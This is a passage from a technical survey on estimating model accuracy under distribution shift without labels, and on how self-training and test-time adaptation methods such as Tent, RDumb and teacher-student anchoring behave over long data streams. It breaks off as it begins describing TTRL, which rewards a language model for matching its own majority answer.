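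Finding the line takes labels for the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They plotted the agreement rate of pairs of networks on familiar data against their agreement rate on shifted data. When the accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines nearly coincided. Since agreement needs no labels, it can supply the slope a and the intercept b in

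Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar inputs and on the new, unlabelled ones.
3. Fit a line to the transformed agreement rates.
4. Use the line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

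For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of images for CIFAR-10's classes, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on familiar images has a transformed accuracy of 1.645. The line converts this to 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. Fitting a line to actual accuracies, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

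A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. The table compares this version's average error, in percentage points, with that of a cruder method that treats the agreement rate as the accuracy. R² measures how well a line fits the agreement rates, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| New data | R² of the agreement line | Error of the line method | Error of raw agreement |
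|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new collection | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The method fails in the last two rows, where neither the agreement rates nor the accuracies fell on a line. A user could have predicted these failures from the agreement rates. Baek and colleagues present this warning as the method's main advantage over other label-free estimates.

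The warning can miss bad estimates, as it does on CIFAR-10.2. The agreement line there fits almost perfectly, but the estimates are off by nearly four points. The accuracy line has a slope of 0.768, while the agreement line has a slope of 0.839. Among the six shifts with strong linear fits, this is the only statistically significant difference in slope. Unlabelled data can show whether the agreement rates form a line, but not whether the accuracies follow the same line.

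The method can use checkpoints saved during a single training run instead of many separately trained networks. When Baek and colleagues did this, their estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But the lines didn't coincide for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, and this work includes no proof of why they coincide for neural networks.

The method also can't detect a shift in which only the correct labels change. Suppose a hospital starts using a stricter definition of "high risk" but its patients stay the same. The networks' answers and agreement rates don't change, so the line predicts no loss of accuracy, although many answers are now wrong. No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect this kind of shift.

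### The source of randomness in fine-tuned models

Most users of large models take a foundation model, which its developer has already trained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for a task. Fine-tuned copies of the same model start out almost identical and may stay too similar for their agreement to fall when their accuracy does.

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways to make the copies differ. They gave each copy different random starting weights in its final layer, the same training data in a different order, or a different random 10% of the data. In some tests they trained only a final layer on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. In others they fine-tuned all the weights of small language models. Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the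 accuracy line. The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score:

| New data | Random final layer | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs from a new collection | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

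Copies trained with different data orders or subsets agreed almost as much on shifted inputs as on familiar ones. A user relying on this agreement would have concluded that accuracy had barely fallen.

Saxena and colleagues offer no theory for the difference, but the case of a final layer trained on fixed features suggests one. Training hardly changes the layer's weights in directions where the training features barely vary. If a shift makes the features vary in those directions, copies of the layer with different starting weights can give different answers, while copies with the same starting weights still agree. Osband and colleagues' random prior functions create disagreement in much the same way.

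This result qualifies the advice drawn from networks trained from scratch. For those networks, Jiang and colleagues found that training on different data produced slightly more disagreement than changing the starting weights, and Baek and colleagues' lines matched regardless of the source of randomness. For lightly fine-tuned models, the source of randomness can determine whether the method works.

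Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, and both accuracy and agreement lay on matching lines. Vision models with different pretraining may follow different accuracy lines, a difference in "effective robustness". The method also failed when Saxena's team compared pretrained models without fine-tuning.

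Even the favourable results should be read with caution. Saxena and colleagues left out shifts on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. This is fair, because a user could apply the same filter. But the refined method's estimates were still off by 13–18% on a collection of household objects in different visual styles, which passed the filter.

### Training a critic to contradict the model

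All these estimates use only the disagreement that ordinary training produces. If every network in the coloured-shapes example has learned colour but the user wants shape, a line fitted to their agreement won't reveal the problem. But one could search for a classifier that uses shape, since it would fit the training data just as well.

That is the idea behind a critic, a second model trained to match the deployed model or the correct labels on familiar data and to contradict the deployed model on new inputs. D-BAT and similar methods use such disagreement to flag individual inputs, whereas a critic shows how much contradiction the familiar data allow over a whole batch. The quantity to maximise is the disagreement discrepancy:

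discrepancy = disagreement rate on new inputs − disagreement rate on familiar inputs.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, describe two methods that use this idea. The first is Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a test for harmful covariate shift. It works as follows:

1. Collect a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
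2. Train a critic to give the correct labels on the original training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new batch.
3. Compare the critic's disagreement rate on the batch with the rate that familiar inputs would produce.
4. Raise an alarm if the new rate is significantly higher.

The second step gives the whole batch about as much weight as a single training example. The critic is therefore unlikely to learn to contradict the deployed model where doing so would make it less accurate on the training data. This tends to limit the contradictions to unfamiliar inputs, as with Țifrea and colleagues' relabelled X-rays.

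The second method, from Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), puts an upper limit on the deployed model's error rate. A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the correct labels, so

error on new data = error on familiar data + discrepancy between the model and the correct labels.

The last term is unknown, but replacing it with a critic's discrepancy gives a valid upper limit if that discrepancy is at least as large. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and a critic disagrees with it on 4% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones. The critic's discrepancy is 30 − 4 = 26 percentage points, so the limit on the model's error rate on new inputs is 5 + 26 = 31%, plus a correction for the finite sample.

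The main weakness is that training may not find the best critic. If it stops at a worse one, with a discrepancy of 15 points, the limit falls to 20%. That looks more precise, but it is false if the true error rate is 25%. The limit also depends on the kind of critic. Marchant and colleagues used critics that add a single trainable layer to the frozen deployed model. If the frozen network keeps no information about shape, such a critic can't learn to use shape, so the limit may not account for the same errors that an ensemble of colour learners would miss.

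A critic can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the deployed model has learned to classify by shape, as the user wants, and correctly labels all the blue triangles that start to arrive. A critic that classifies by colour fits the training data perfectly but disagrees with the model on every new input. This disagreement is a reason for caution, because it shows that the training data did not determine how to label the new inputs, but it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate.

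### A flaw in how critics learn

Training can't maximise the disagreement rate directly, because a tiny change in a network's weights usually leaves all its labels unchanged, which gives no information about how to adjust the weights. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, the surrogate losses used by Detectron and by Rosenfeld and Garg can both lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

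Detectron's loss for contradicting label y in a problem with K classes is

−(1/(K − 1)) Σ ln p_c, summed over every class c other than y.

The loss rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over all the other classes, although a high probability for one of them would be enough to contradict the model. Suppose there are five classes, the deployed model correctly outputs class 1 for a certain kind of familiar input, and such inputs carry twice as much weight in the new batch as in the familiar data. The best critic would contradict the model on these inputs, since it would gain two units of disagreement on the new data and lose one unit of agreement on the familiar data. But the loss is lowest when the critic gives probability 1/3 to class 1 and 1/6 to each of the others, which leaves class 1 the most probable, so the critic agrees with the model.

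Marchant and colleagues instead propose the loss −ln(1 − p_y), which penalises only the probability the critic gives to the label it is meant to contradict. In the example, the critic would still give class 1 a probability of 1/3, but could now put the remaining 2/3 on class 2 and contradict the model.

They also state a theorem that minimising the new loss always leads to the best critic in the limit of unlimited data and capacity. The example suggests that the theorem needs a further condition. The new loss doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining 2/3, so an even split also minimises it, and with an even split the critic still outputs class 1. The new loss no longer favours an even split, but it still allows one.

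Marchant and colleagues compared this loss with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of shifts and models, and it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Its error limits were also more reliable, but when the user asked for high confidence, the limits from both losses failed more often than they should have.

Marchant and colleagues also tested Detectron on records of heart disease patients, sorted into five levels of severity. The positive cases for the AUROC were batches from a shifted population:

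| Patients in the batch | AUROC with Detectron's loss | AUROC with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.00 |

With only two classes the losses are equivalent, so the flaw doesn't affect tests that merely separate healthy patients from sick ones.

### Monitoring without the training data

Detectron needs the original training data each time it trains a critic. This is a problem for a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that avoids both storing the data and training new critics. It has three stages:

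1. Train a network whose last step produces a probability distribution over its raw outputs instead of one fixed set. The average prediction serves as the deployed model.
2. Draw many batches of familiar inputs that the network did not train on. For each batch, sample many alternative sets of answers from the network, measure how often each set differs from the deployed model's answers, and record the highest rate.
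3. Do the same for each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if its highest rate is above, say, 90% of the recorded ones.

If the new inputs come from the familiar distribution, the 90% threshold gives a false alarm about 10% of the time. A user who checks one batch a week should expect about five false alarms a year.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with several alternatives on three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy: heart disease patients from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17's tissue slides. One alternative trains a classifier to tell familiar inputs from new ones, whether or not the shift is harmful. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs:

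| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Ordinary deep ensemble | 13%, 32%, 64% | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% |
| Familiar-or-new classifier | 15%, 51%, 98% | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% |

D3M is more convenient than Detectron but did worse in six of the nine comparisons. Its results also varied a lot between training runs. With 20 heart disease patients, it had a detection rate of 25% with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, which makes a single deployment hard to trust. Both methods did very well on Camelyon17, where the agreement line had failed, so detecting that something is wrong can be much easier than estimating how much accuracy has fallen.

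All three shifts in the table were harmful, so it can't show whether the methods ignore harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with hospital records. They trained a model on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and monitored it as the share of older patients grew, performance fell and every method detected the change.

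D3M's theoretical guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover every harmless shift. Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised version with two classes, in which the correct label for an input never changes. They call a shift deteriorating if some alternative model that is accurate on familiar data disagrees with the deployed model more on new data than on familiar data. On other shifts, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level when there are enough training data. But the arrival of blue triangles counts as a deteriorating shift even when the deployed model labels them all correctly, because the colour critic disagrees with it about them.

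Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which a deteriorating shift must reduce accuracy, but no shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement between the two models to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how much the shift can change the probability of any event and ε limits how often the alternative model is wrong on familiar data. Disagreement on an input is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. The evidence that D3M distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones is therefore experimental.

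The analysis also finds that more data won't help if the alternative models can disagree with the deployed model at least as much on familiar inputs as on new ones. The idealised test may then detect a deteriorating shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because the alternative models can disagree with it less on familiar inputs.

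### What a few labels add

A small, steady supply of labels removes the need to assume that disagreement tracks error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A second model labels all of them, and the monitor combines three rates. In its basic form, the estimate is

error rate = disagreement on unlabelled inputs + (true error − disagreement on labelled inputs),

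where disagreement is between the deployed model and the second model. Suppose they disagree on 12% of unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs they disagree on 10%, but the deployed model is actually wrong on 15%. The labels show that disagreement understates error by five points, so the estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. If the two models share many mistakes, the correction will be larger, but the estimate is still right on average.

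The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment began. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of that average exceeds the model's normal error rate by more than the user tolerates. Its limit on false alarms requires no assumption about the second model's accuracy and applies to the whole deployment, not just to each batch. By contrast, if each of ten independent batches has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 65%. With labels, the monitor can also detect changes in what counts as correct, such as the hospital's stricter definition of "high risk".

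Detecting the harm takes time and labels. In one experiment, gradually noisier images pushed the average error rate past the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, after using 760 labels. A monitor that used only the labelled inputs raised one at about step 800, and one that used no labels raised none during the experiment. When a small language model began receiving harder questions, its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using labels alone.

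A better second model shortened the delay. In a version that adjusted how much it relied on the unlabelled inputs, the alarm came at step 509 when a 3-billion-parameter model supplied the extra labels, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. These delays aren't directly comparable with D3M's batches of 10 to 50 inputs, because the monitor raises an alarm only after the average over its whole history has risen and there is strong evidence of the rise. Someone who needs a quick warning could use a critic to decide when to collect more labels, and then use those labels to check whether the model has become less accurate.

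## How do classifiers trained on their own labels behave when the data change?

Classifiers that train on their own labels tend to improve after a shift if most of their first labels for the new data are right. If too many are wrong, further training can make the errors permanent. Classifiers that keep adapting while in use often gain accuracy at first, then fall below their starting accuracy unless they are kept close to the original model. Regularly resetting them is the simplest safeguard and one of the most effective.

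### A small shift and a large one

In the pseudo-label loop, a classifier repeatedly retrains on its own most confident labels. Whether this repairs an outdated boundary depends on the size of the shift. Suppose a classifier separates classes A and B by a single sensor reading. In the training data, A is spread evenly from −5 to −1 and B from 1 to 5, so the boundary is at 0. The loop keeps a label only if the reading is more than 1 away from the boundary. It then retrains only on the examples it kept from the new data, and places the new boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes.

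Now the sensor drifts and adds 1.5 to every reading. Class A runs from −3.5 to 0.5, and the classifier mislabels the eighth of its examples that lie above 0. The loop discards these examples because they are close to the boundary. The closest examples it keeps are at −1 and 2.5, so the boundary moves to 0.75 and every label is correct. Further rounds move the boundary closer to 1.5, the true midpoint between the classes.

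If the sensor adds 3 instead, class A runs from −2 to 2 and the classifier mislabels half of it. The loop keeps the mistakes between 1 and 2 because they are far enough from the boundary. The closest kept examples are at −1 and 1, so the boundary stays at 0 however often the loop repeats. A stricter threshold wouldn't help. Class A has no readings below −2, so keeping only labels more than 2 from the boundary would leave no examples labelled A. Amini and colleagues point out that a very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased.

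The same total drift does no lasting harm if it comes in two stages of 1.5. After the first stage, the self-training loop moves the boundary to about 1.5, and the same adjustment happens after the second.

### When the data move gradually

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that at every stage some linear classifier separates nearly all the data with a margin m on each side of the boundary. From one stage to the next, no example moves further than s, which must be less than m, and the classes stay in the same proportions. If the classes are perfectly separable and unlabelled data are unlimited, then

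loss after a stage ≤ [2 / (1 − s/m)] × loss before it.

A classifier that starts with no loss makes no errors at any stage, because its loss stays at zero and the error rate is never higher than the loss. But if each stage moves the data by half the margin, the loss can grow by a factor of 4 per stage, so a loss of 0.1% could reach 25.6% after four stages. This is a worst case, although Kumar and colleagues constructed an example in which the loss doubles every two stages. In another example, combining two small stages into a single jump makes the original classifier wrong on every input, and self-training on the final data corrects none of the errors.

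Their experiments compared gradual self-training with two alternatives, self-training on the final stage only and self-training on all the unlabelled data at once. One task was to recognise digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, after training on digits rotated by at most 5. Another was to classify American high-school portraits as male or female, with labels for photographs from 1905 to 1935 and a test on photographs from 1969 to 1973. The table gives accuracy on the final stage:

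| Data | No self-training | Final stage only | All stages at once | Stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | 48% | 50% | 93% | 99% |
| Rotated digits | 32% | 33% | 38% | 88% |
| Portraits | 75% | 77% | 79% | 84% |

The classifiers in the last two columns had the same unlabelled data to learn from, so the order accounts for the difference between them.

For self-training to help, the individual inputs have to change gradually, not just the overall mix. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the slow rotation with a growing share of fully rotated digits, the gain disappeared and accuracy was 34%. A hospital that replaces its scanners one at a time has the same kind of shift, because the share of images from new scanners grows slowly but each of those images differs abruptly from the old ones.

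Self-training also needs regularisation, which restricts how a network can fit its data. The classifier's predictions already match all its pseudo-labels, so an unrestricted network can fit them perfectly without moving its boundary. Regularisation pushes the boundary towards a position with more room on each side. In a separate comparison, accuracy on the rotated digits fell from 84% to 46% without explicit regularisation. Training on probabilities instead of definite labels had a similar effect, giving 44%. In ordinary training, more data often removes the need for regularisation, but it didn't here.

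### How correct labels can spread

A second theory doesn't need intermediate stages. It relies on connections among the new inputs themselves. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image, can make them coincide. A class has the expansion property if every small group S within it has a much larger neighbourhood:

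P(neighbourhood of S) ≥ c × P(S).

Training must also penalise the classifier for giving neighbours different labels. If a group of dog photographs has the wrong pseudo-label, expansion guarantees that the group has many neighbours with the right one. To keep the wrong label for the group, the classifier would have to either label those neighbours differently, which is penalised, or depart from their correct pseudo-labels.

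The theorem requires c to be greater than 3 and the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of every class. If μ is the share of inputs that a small change can move into another class, then

final error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × pseudo-label error + [2c / (c − 1)] × μ.

For example, suppose 20% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, c is 5 and μ is 0.1%. The final error is then at most 10% + 0.25% = 10.25%, about half the error rate of the pseudo-labels.

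Requiring neighbouring readings to have the same label can correct errors that the plain loop keeps. In the sensor example, if the sensor adds 2.2, class A reaches 1.2, and the plain loop gets stuck at 0 because it keeps a few wrong labels. But only 30% of class A has the wrong pseudo-label. A classifier that must label neighbouring readings alike can't put its boundary inside class A, so it has to label the whole class either A or B. Choosing A contradicts fewer pseudo-labels, so the errors disappear. When the sensor adds 3, exactly half of class A's pseudo-labels are wrong, and both choices contradict the same number. With a larger shift, the wrong choice contradicts fewer.

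Expansion is hard to check on real data. The images in any finite dataset are too far apart to be neighbours, so Wei and colleagues used an image generator to find examples of misclassified images with correctly classified neighbours. These examples make expansion plausible for photographs, but a user with a new dataset can't easily measure c, and can't tell without labels whether fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong.

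### The quality of the first labels

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early success of self-training. The researchers trained a strong "teacher" classifier on ImageNet and used it to label 300 million other images. They then trained a larger "student" network on both sets, distorting the images and switching off parts of the network at random. The student became the next teacher, and the process repeated.

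The gains on altered versions of ImageNet were large for the time. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, rose from 61.0% to 83.7%. A standard measure of error on corrupted images fell from 45.7 to 28.3, and a measure of how often slight changes to an image change the classifier's answer fell from 27.8 to 12.2. The noise may have encouraged the kind of consistency that Wei's theory requires. But the student was also larger and trained on far more images, so these figures don't isolate the effect of self-training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet also rose, so it's unclear how much of the gain was effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on familiar data predicts.

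Pseudo-labels are much less reliable when the classifier that produces them hasn't been trained on anything like the new data. In *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Wang and Long (2021) studied this using VisDA-2017, a dataset for testing whether classifiers trained on computer-rendered objects can recognise real ones. Without a shift, each class was about as common among the pseudo-labels as among the true labels. Under covariate shift, four of the twelve classes almost vanished from the pseudo-labels because the classifier assigned their images to other classes.

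They measured this bias as half the sum of the absolute differences between each class's true share and its share of the pseudo-labels. If two classes are equally common but 76% of the pseudo-labels name the first, the bias is 0.26, and at least 26% of the pseudo-labels must be wrong. In the VisDA experiment, the pseudo-labels became more accurate during self-training, but the bias stayed at about 0.26, which limited their accuracy to about 74%.

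The shift also made wrong pseudo-labels harder to filter out. The AUROC of confidence for separating right pseudo-labels from wrong ones fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Liu and colleagues therefore added a check against the original labelled data. Their method trains a second classifier on the pseudo-labels alone, then adjusts the features both classifiers share so that the second one also does well on the original data, because a classifier trained on bad pseudo-labels would probably fail there. The method beat earlier ones on 23 of 25 tasks, but it requires access to the original data.

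Better features can also improve the first labels. Contrastive pretraining teaches a network, without labels, to represent altered copies of one image similarly and different images differently. In *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tested this pretraining with and without self-training on eight image datasets. Under distribution shift, average accuracy was 49% with ordinary training, 57% with self-training, 62% with contrastive pretraining and 68% with both. Without a shift, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

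The coloured-shapes example illustrates their explanation. Suppose both colour and shape predict the label in the training data, but only shape does in the new data. A classifier that relies on colour gives the new images pseudo-labels based on colour, and retraining on those labels reinforces that reliance. Garg and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that contrastive pretraining can strengthen the feature that still predicts the label, here shape, without removing the misleading one. The first pseudo-labels then mostly follow shape. Because colour doesn't predict these pseudo-labels, self-training reduces the classifier's reliance on it. Without a shift, there is no misleading feature of this kind to unlearn, which would explain the small gain.

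The pretraining had to include unlabelled images from the new distribution. When Garg and colleagues pretrained only on images from the original distribution and then applied self-training, the model did about as well on average as with standard pretraining alone.

### Adapting while in use

A deployed classifier may have to answer each batch of inputs as it arrives, with no time for several rounds of retraining. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a method for this that many later ones build on. It uses the normalisation layers found in many image networks. Such a layer standardises each internal feature x by its mean μ and standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

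output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β.

Tent recalculates μ and σ from each new batch. It then adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to lower the entropy of the network's predictions. The justification is that lower-entropy predictions tend to be right more often, even on corrupted images.

On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating μ and σ alone lowered it to 17.3%, so most of the improvement came from a step that doesn't use the model's own predictions. On corrupted ImageNet images, the error rate was 49.9% with recalculation alone and 44.0% with Tent.

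Tent also depends on how accurate the initial predictions are. A network trained on house numbers had an error rate of 18.2% on handwritten digits, and Tent lowered it to 10.0%. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error rate of 71.3% on house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8%, because lowering the entropy of mostly wrong predictions made the network more confident in them.

### Small, mixed and ordered batches

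Early tests of Tent used large, shuffled batches with one kind of corruption at a time. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, found that Tent can fail when batches are small, when they mix several kinds of shift, or when some classes are much more common than others at a given moment. Data from a wildlife camera could easily meet all three conditions.

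Recalculating μ and σ causes much of the problem. A mean from two or three images is unreliable, and a mean from a mixture of foggy and noisy images suits neither. If a batch contains only dogs, subtracting its mean may remove much of what distinguishes dogs from other animals. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports a similar weakness on real changes over time. On satellite images, the accuracy of methods based on batch statistics fell nearly to chance with the smallest batches.

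Networks that normalise each input separately avoid this problem, and Niu and colleagues found them more stable. But under the strongest noise, even such a network gradually came to give every image the same label. Tent allows this because it minimises entropy, which is lowest when a network gives one class a probability of 1, and doesn't penalise choosing the same class every time. In this kind of failure, called collapse, the self-generated signal keeps improving while accuracy falls. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds that the network's internal features become highly correlated during collapse, which makes them less useful for telling inputs apart.

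Niu and colleagues responded with a method called SAR. It ignores predictions with high entropy, which often produce large, disruptive updates, and looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on entropy. It also restores the original weights if average entropy falls too low. This last rule treats extreme confidence as a sign of failure, even though the training objective rewards it.

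### Resets and long streams

An adaptation method can look stable only because the test is too short. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual benchmark, in which one corruption gradually replaces another. They kept the difficulty constant so that a fall in accuracy would reflect the adaptation rather than harder images. All but one of the existing methods ended up less accurate than the same network without adaptation.

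RDumb adapts as usual but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. On the streams of medium difficulty, the unadapted network was 17.3% accurate and Tent 1.4%. ETA, which uses the same training objective as RDumb but never resets, was 1.1% accurate, compared with 38.9% for RDumb. EATA, which adds a penalty to ETA's objective for moving far from the original weights, reached 35.4%.

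Resets sacrifice little accuracy because the network adapts quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, then declined more slowly than it had improved. The interval between resets also made little difference. On the corruptions used to choose it, accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with every 2,000. However, resets don't always improve on an unadapted network. On the hardest streams, one network was 9.3% accurate without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb.

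### Anchors to the original model

Another common safeguard is to train the adapting network, called the student, to match the predictions of a second network, called the teacher. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's. Typically, each new teacher weight is 99.9% the old weight and 0.1% the student's. The share that comes from the original model is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Updating the teacher slowly therefore delays the spread of the student's errors but doesn't stop it.

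Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tried freezing the teacher's weights. They compared four teacher-student methods on five long streams with batches of 10 and 64 images. Accuracy ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted network's in 21 of 40 tests when the teacher's weights were updated, and in three when they were frozen.

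The table gives average accuracy on the five streams and results for the only stream that doesn't repeat its images, which comes from Press and colleagues' benchmark. AdaContrast is one of the four teacher-student methods.

| Method | Five streams, batches of 10 | Five streams, batches of 64 | Non-repeating stream, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4% | 36.4% | 16.8% |
| Recalculated μ and σ only | 42.1% | 46.4% | 27.3% |
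| Tent | 14.5% | 17.4% | 1.2% |
| EATA | 47.6% | 50.5% | 36.3% |
| RDumb | 46.2% | 53.3% | 37.0% |
| AdaContrast, moving teacher | 26.0% | 38.2% | 2.4% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 48.8% | 50.4% | 23.6% |

Freezing the teacher prevents the worst failures, but methods that do so should be compared with recalculating μ and σ alone, as well as with no adaptation. On the non-repeating stream with batches of 64, all four methods with frozen teachers did worse than recalculation. RDumb did about ten points better than recalculation. The other four streams repeat the same images 20 times, which would be rare in real deployments.

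Freezing the teacher can also lower the accuracy of a student that was adapting well. For a method called CoTTA, it cut accuracy on the long ImageNet-C stream from 52.8% to 35.4% with batches of 64. Sójka and colleagues suspect that the moving teacher would eventually fail. When they made it move ten times more slowly, it beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions of the stream but fell well below it by the 100th. Whether to freeze the teacher therefore depends on how long the system will run, which its operator may not know in advance.

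*Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) presents anchored confidence, a method for repeated self-training on a fixed set of inputs. The method uses the model's earlier predictions instead of its earlier weights, blending each new pseudo-label with a vote among earlier predictions for the same input. Only predictions more confident than a running average count in the vote. Suppose the current label is B, but eight of ten earlier votes were for A and two were for B. If the vote has a weight of 0.3, the training target is 24% A and 76% B, so the network isn't trained to predict B with full confidence.

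This improved self-training by 8% under changes of domain and 16% under image corruptions, with almost no extra computation. Joo and Klabjan also prove that the vote becomes reliable as predictions accumulate, if the predictions it counts are right more than half the time on average. With an average accuracy of 70%, their formula limits the vote's error to about 4% after 100 predictions. But the proof assumes that mistakes in different rounds are independent. Successive versions of one network probably repeat many of the same mistakes, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

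### Adding some gold labels

Even a small set of gold labels can keep self-training from going wrong, and the labels don't have to come from the new distribution. In *MAST*, Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find animal sounds in recordings from an Indonesian rainforest. Experts had labelled recordings from one day at one site. The detector first learned from pseudo-labels on recordings made under many other conditions, then trained again on the expert labels.

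Xu and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the sounds and raises few false alarms. At other sites, F1 rose from 0.447 to 0.544 after one round and 0.572 after two. On familiar recordings from the original site, it fell from 0.792 to 0.734. On recordings of Spanish birds, F1 improved both at new sites and on familiar data.

A comparison of training schedules shows what the expert labels contributed. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks its detections, whatever the alarm threshold. All the figures are for new sites in the rainforest after at most one round:

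| Training | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 0.447 | 0.257 |
| Pseudo-labels only | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| More training on expert labels only | 0.189 | 0.179 |
| Both kinds mixed together | 0.259 | 0.389 |
| Pseudo-labels, then expert labels | 0.544 | 0.386 |

Pseudo-labels alone made the detector worse, and so did more training on the expert labels alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that the order is essential, because mixing the two kinds of label gave a much lower F1 than training on one kind after the other. But average precision was almost the same either way. The detector trained on mixed labels seems to rank sounds about as well but to have confidence scores that are badly matched to the alarm threshold. A user could perhaps correct this with a few labelled recordings from the new sites.

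## Why does rewarding a language model's own majority answer help and then fail?

Rewarding a language model for matching its own majority answer makes it more consistent, which helps when the answers it already favours tend to be right. Training can also improve a model whose majority answers are often wrong, because all questions share one set of weights and unrelated errors largely cancel when a training step combines many questions. Errors that follow a common pattern add up instead. Over a long run, such a pattern can come to dominate the model's answers, and the reward then keeps rising while accuracy falls.

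### Test-time reinforcement learning

In TTRL, the test-time training method of Zuo and colleagues, a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority vote on its question and 0 if it doesn't. To calculate the response's advantage, TTRL subtracts the average reward for that question's responses and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

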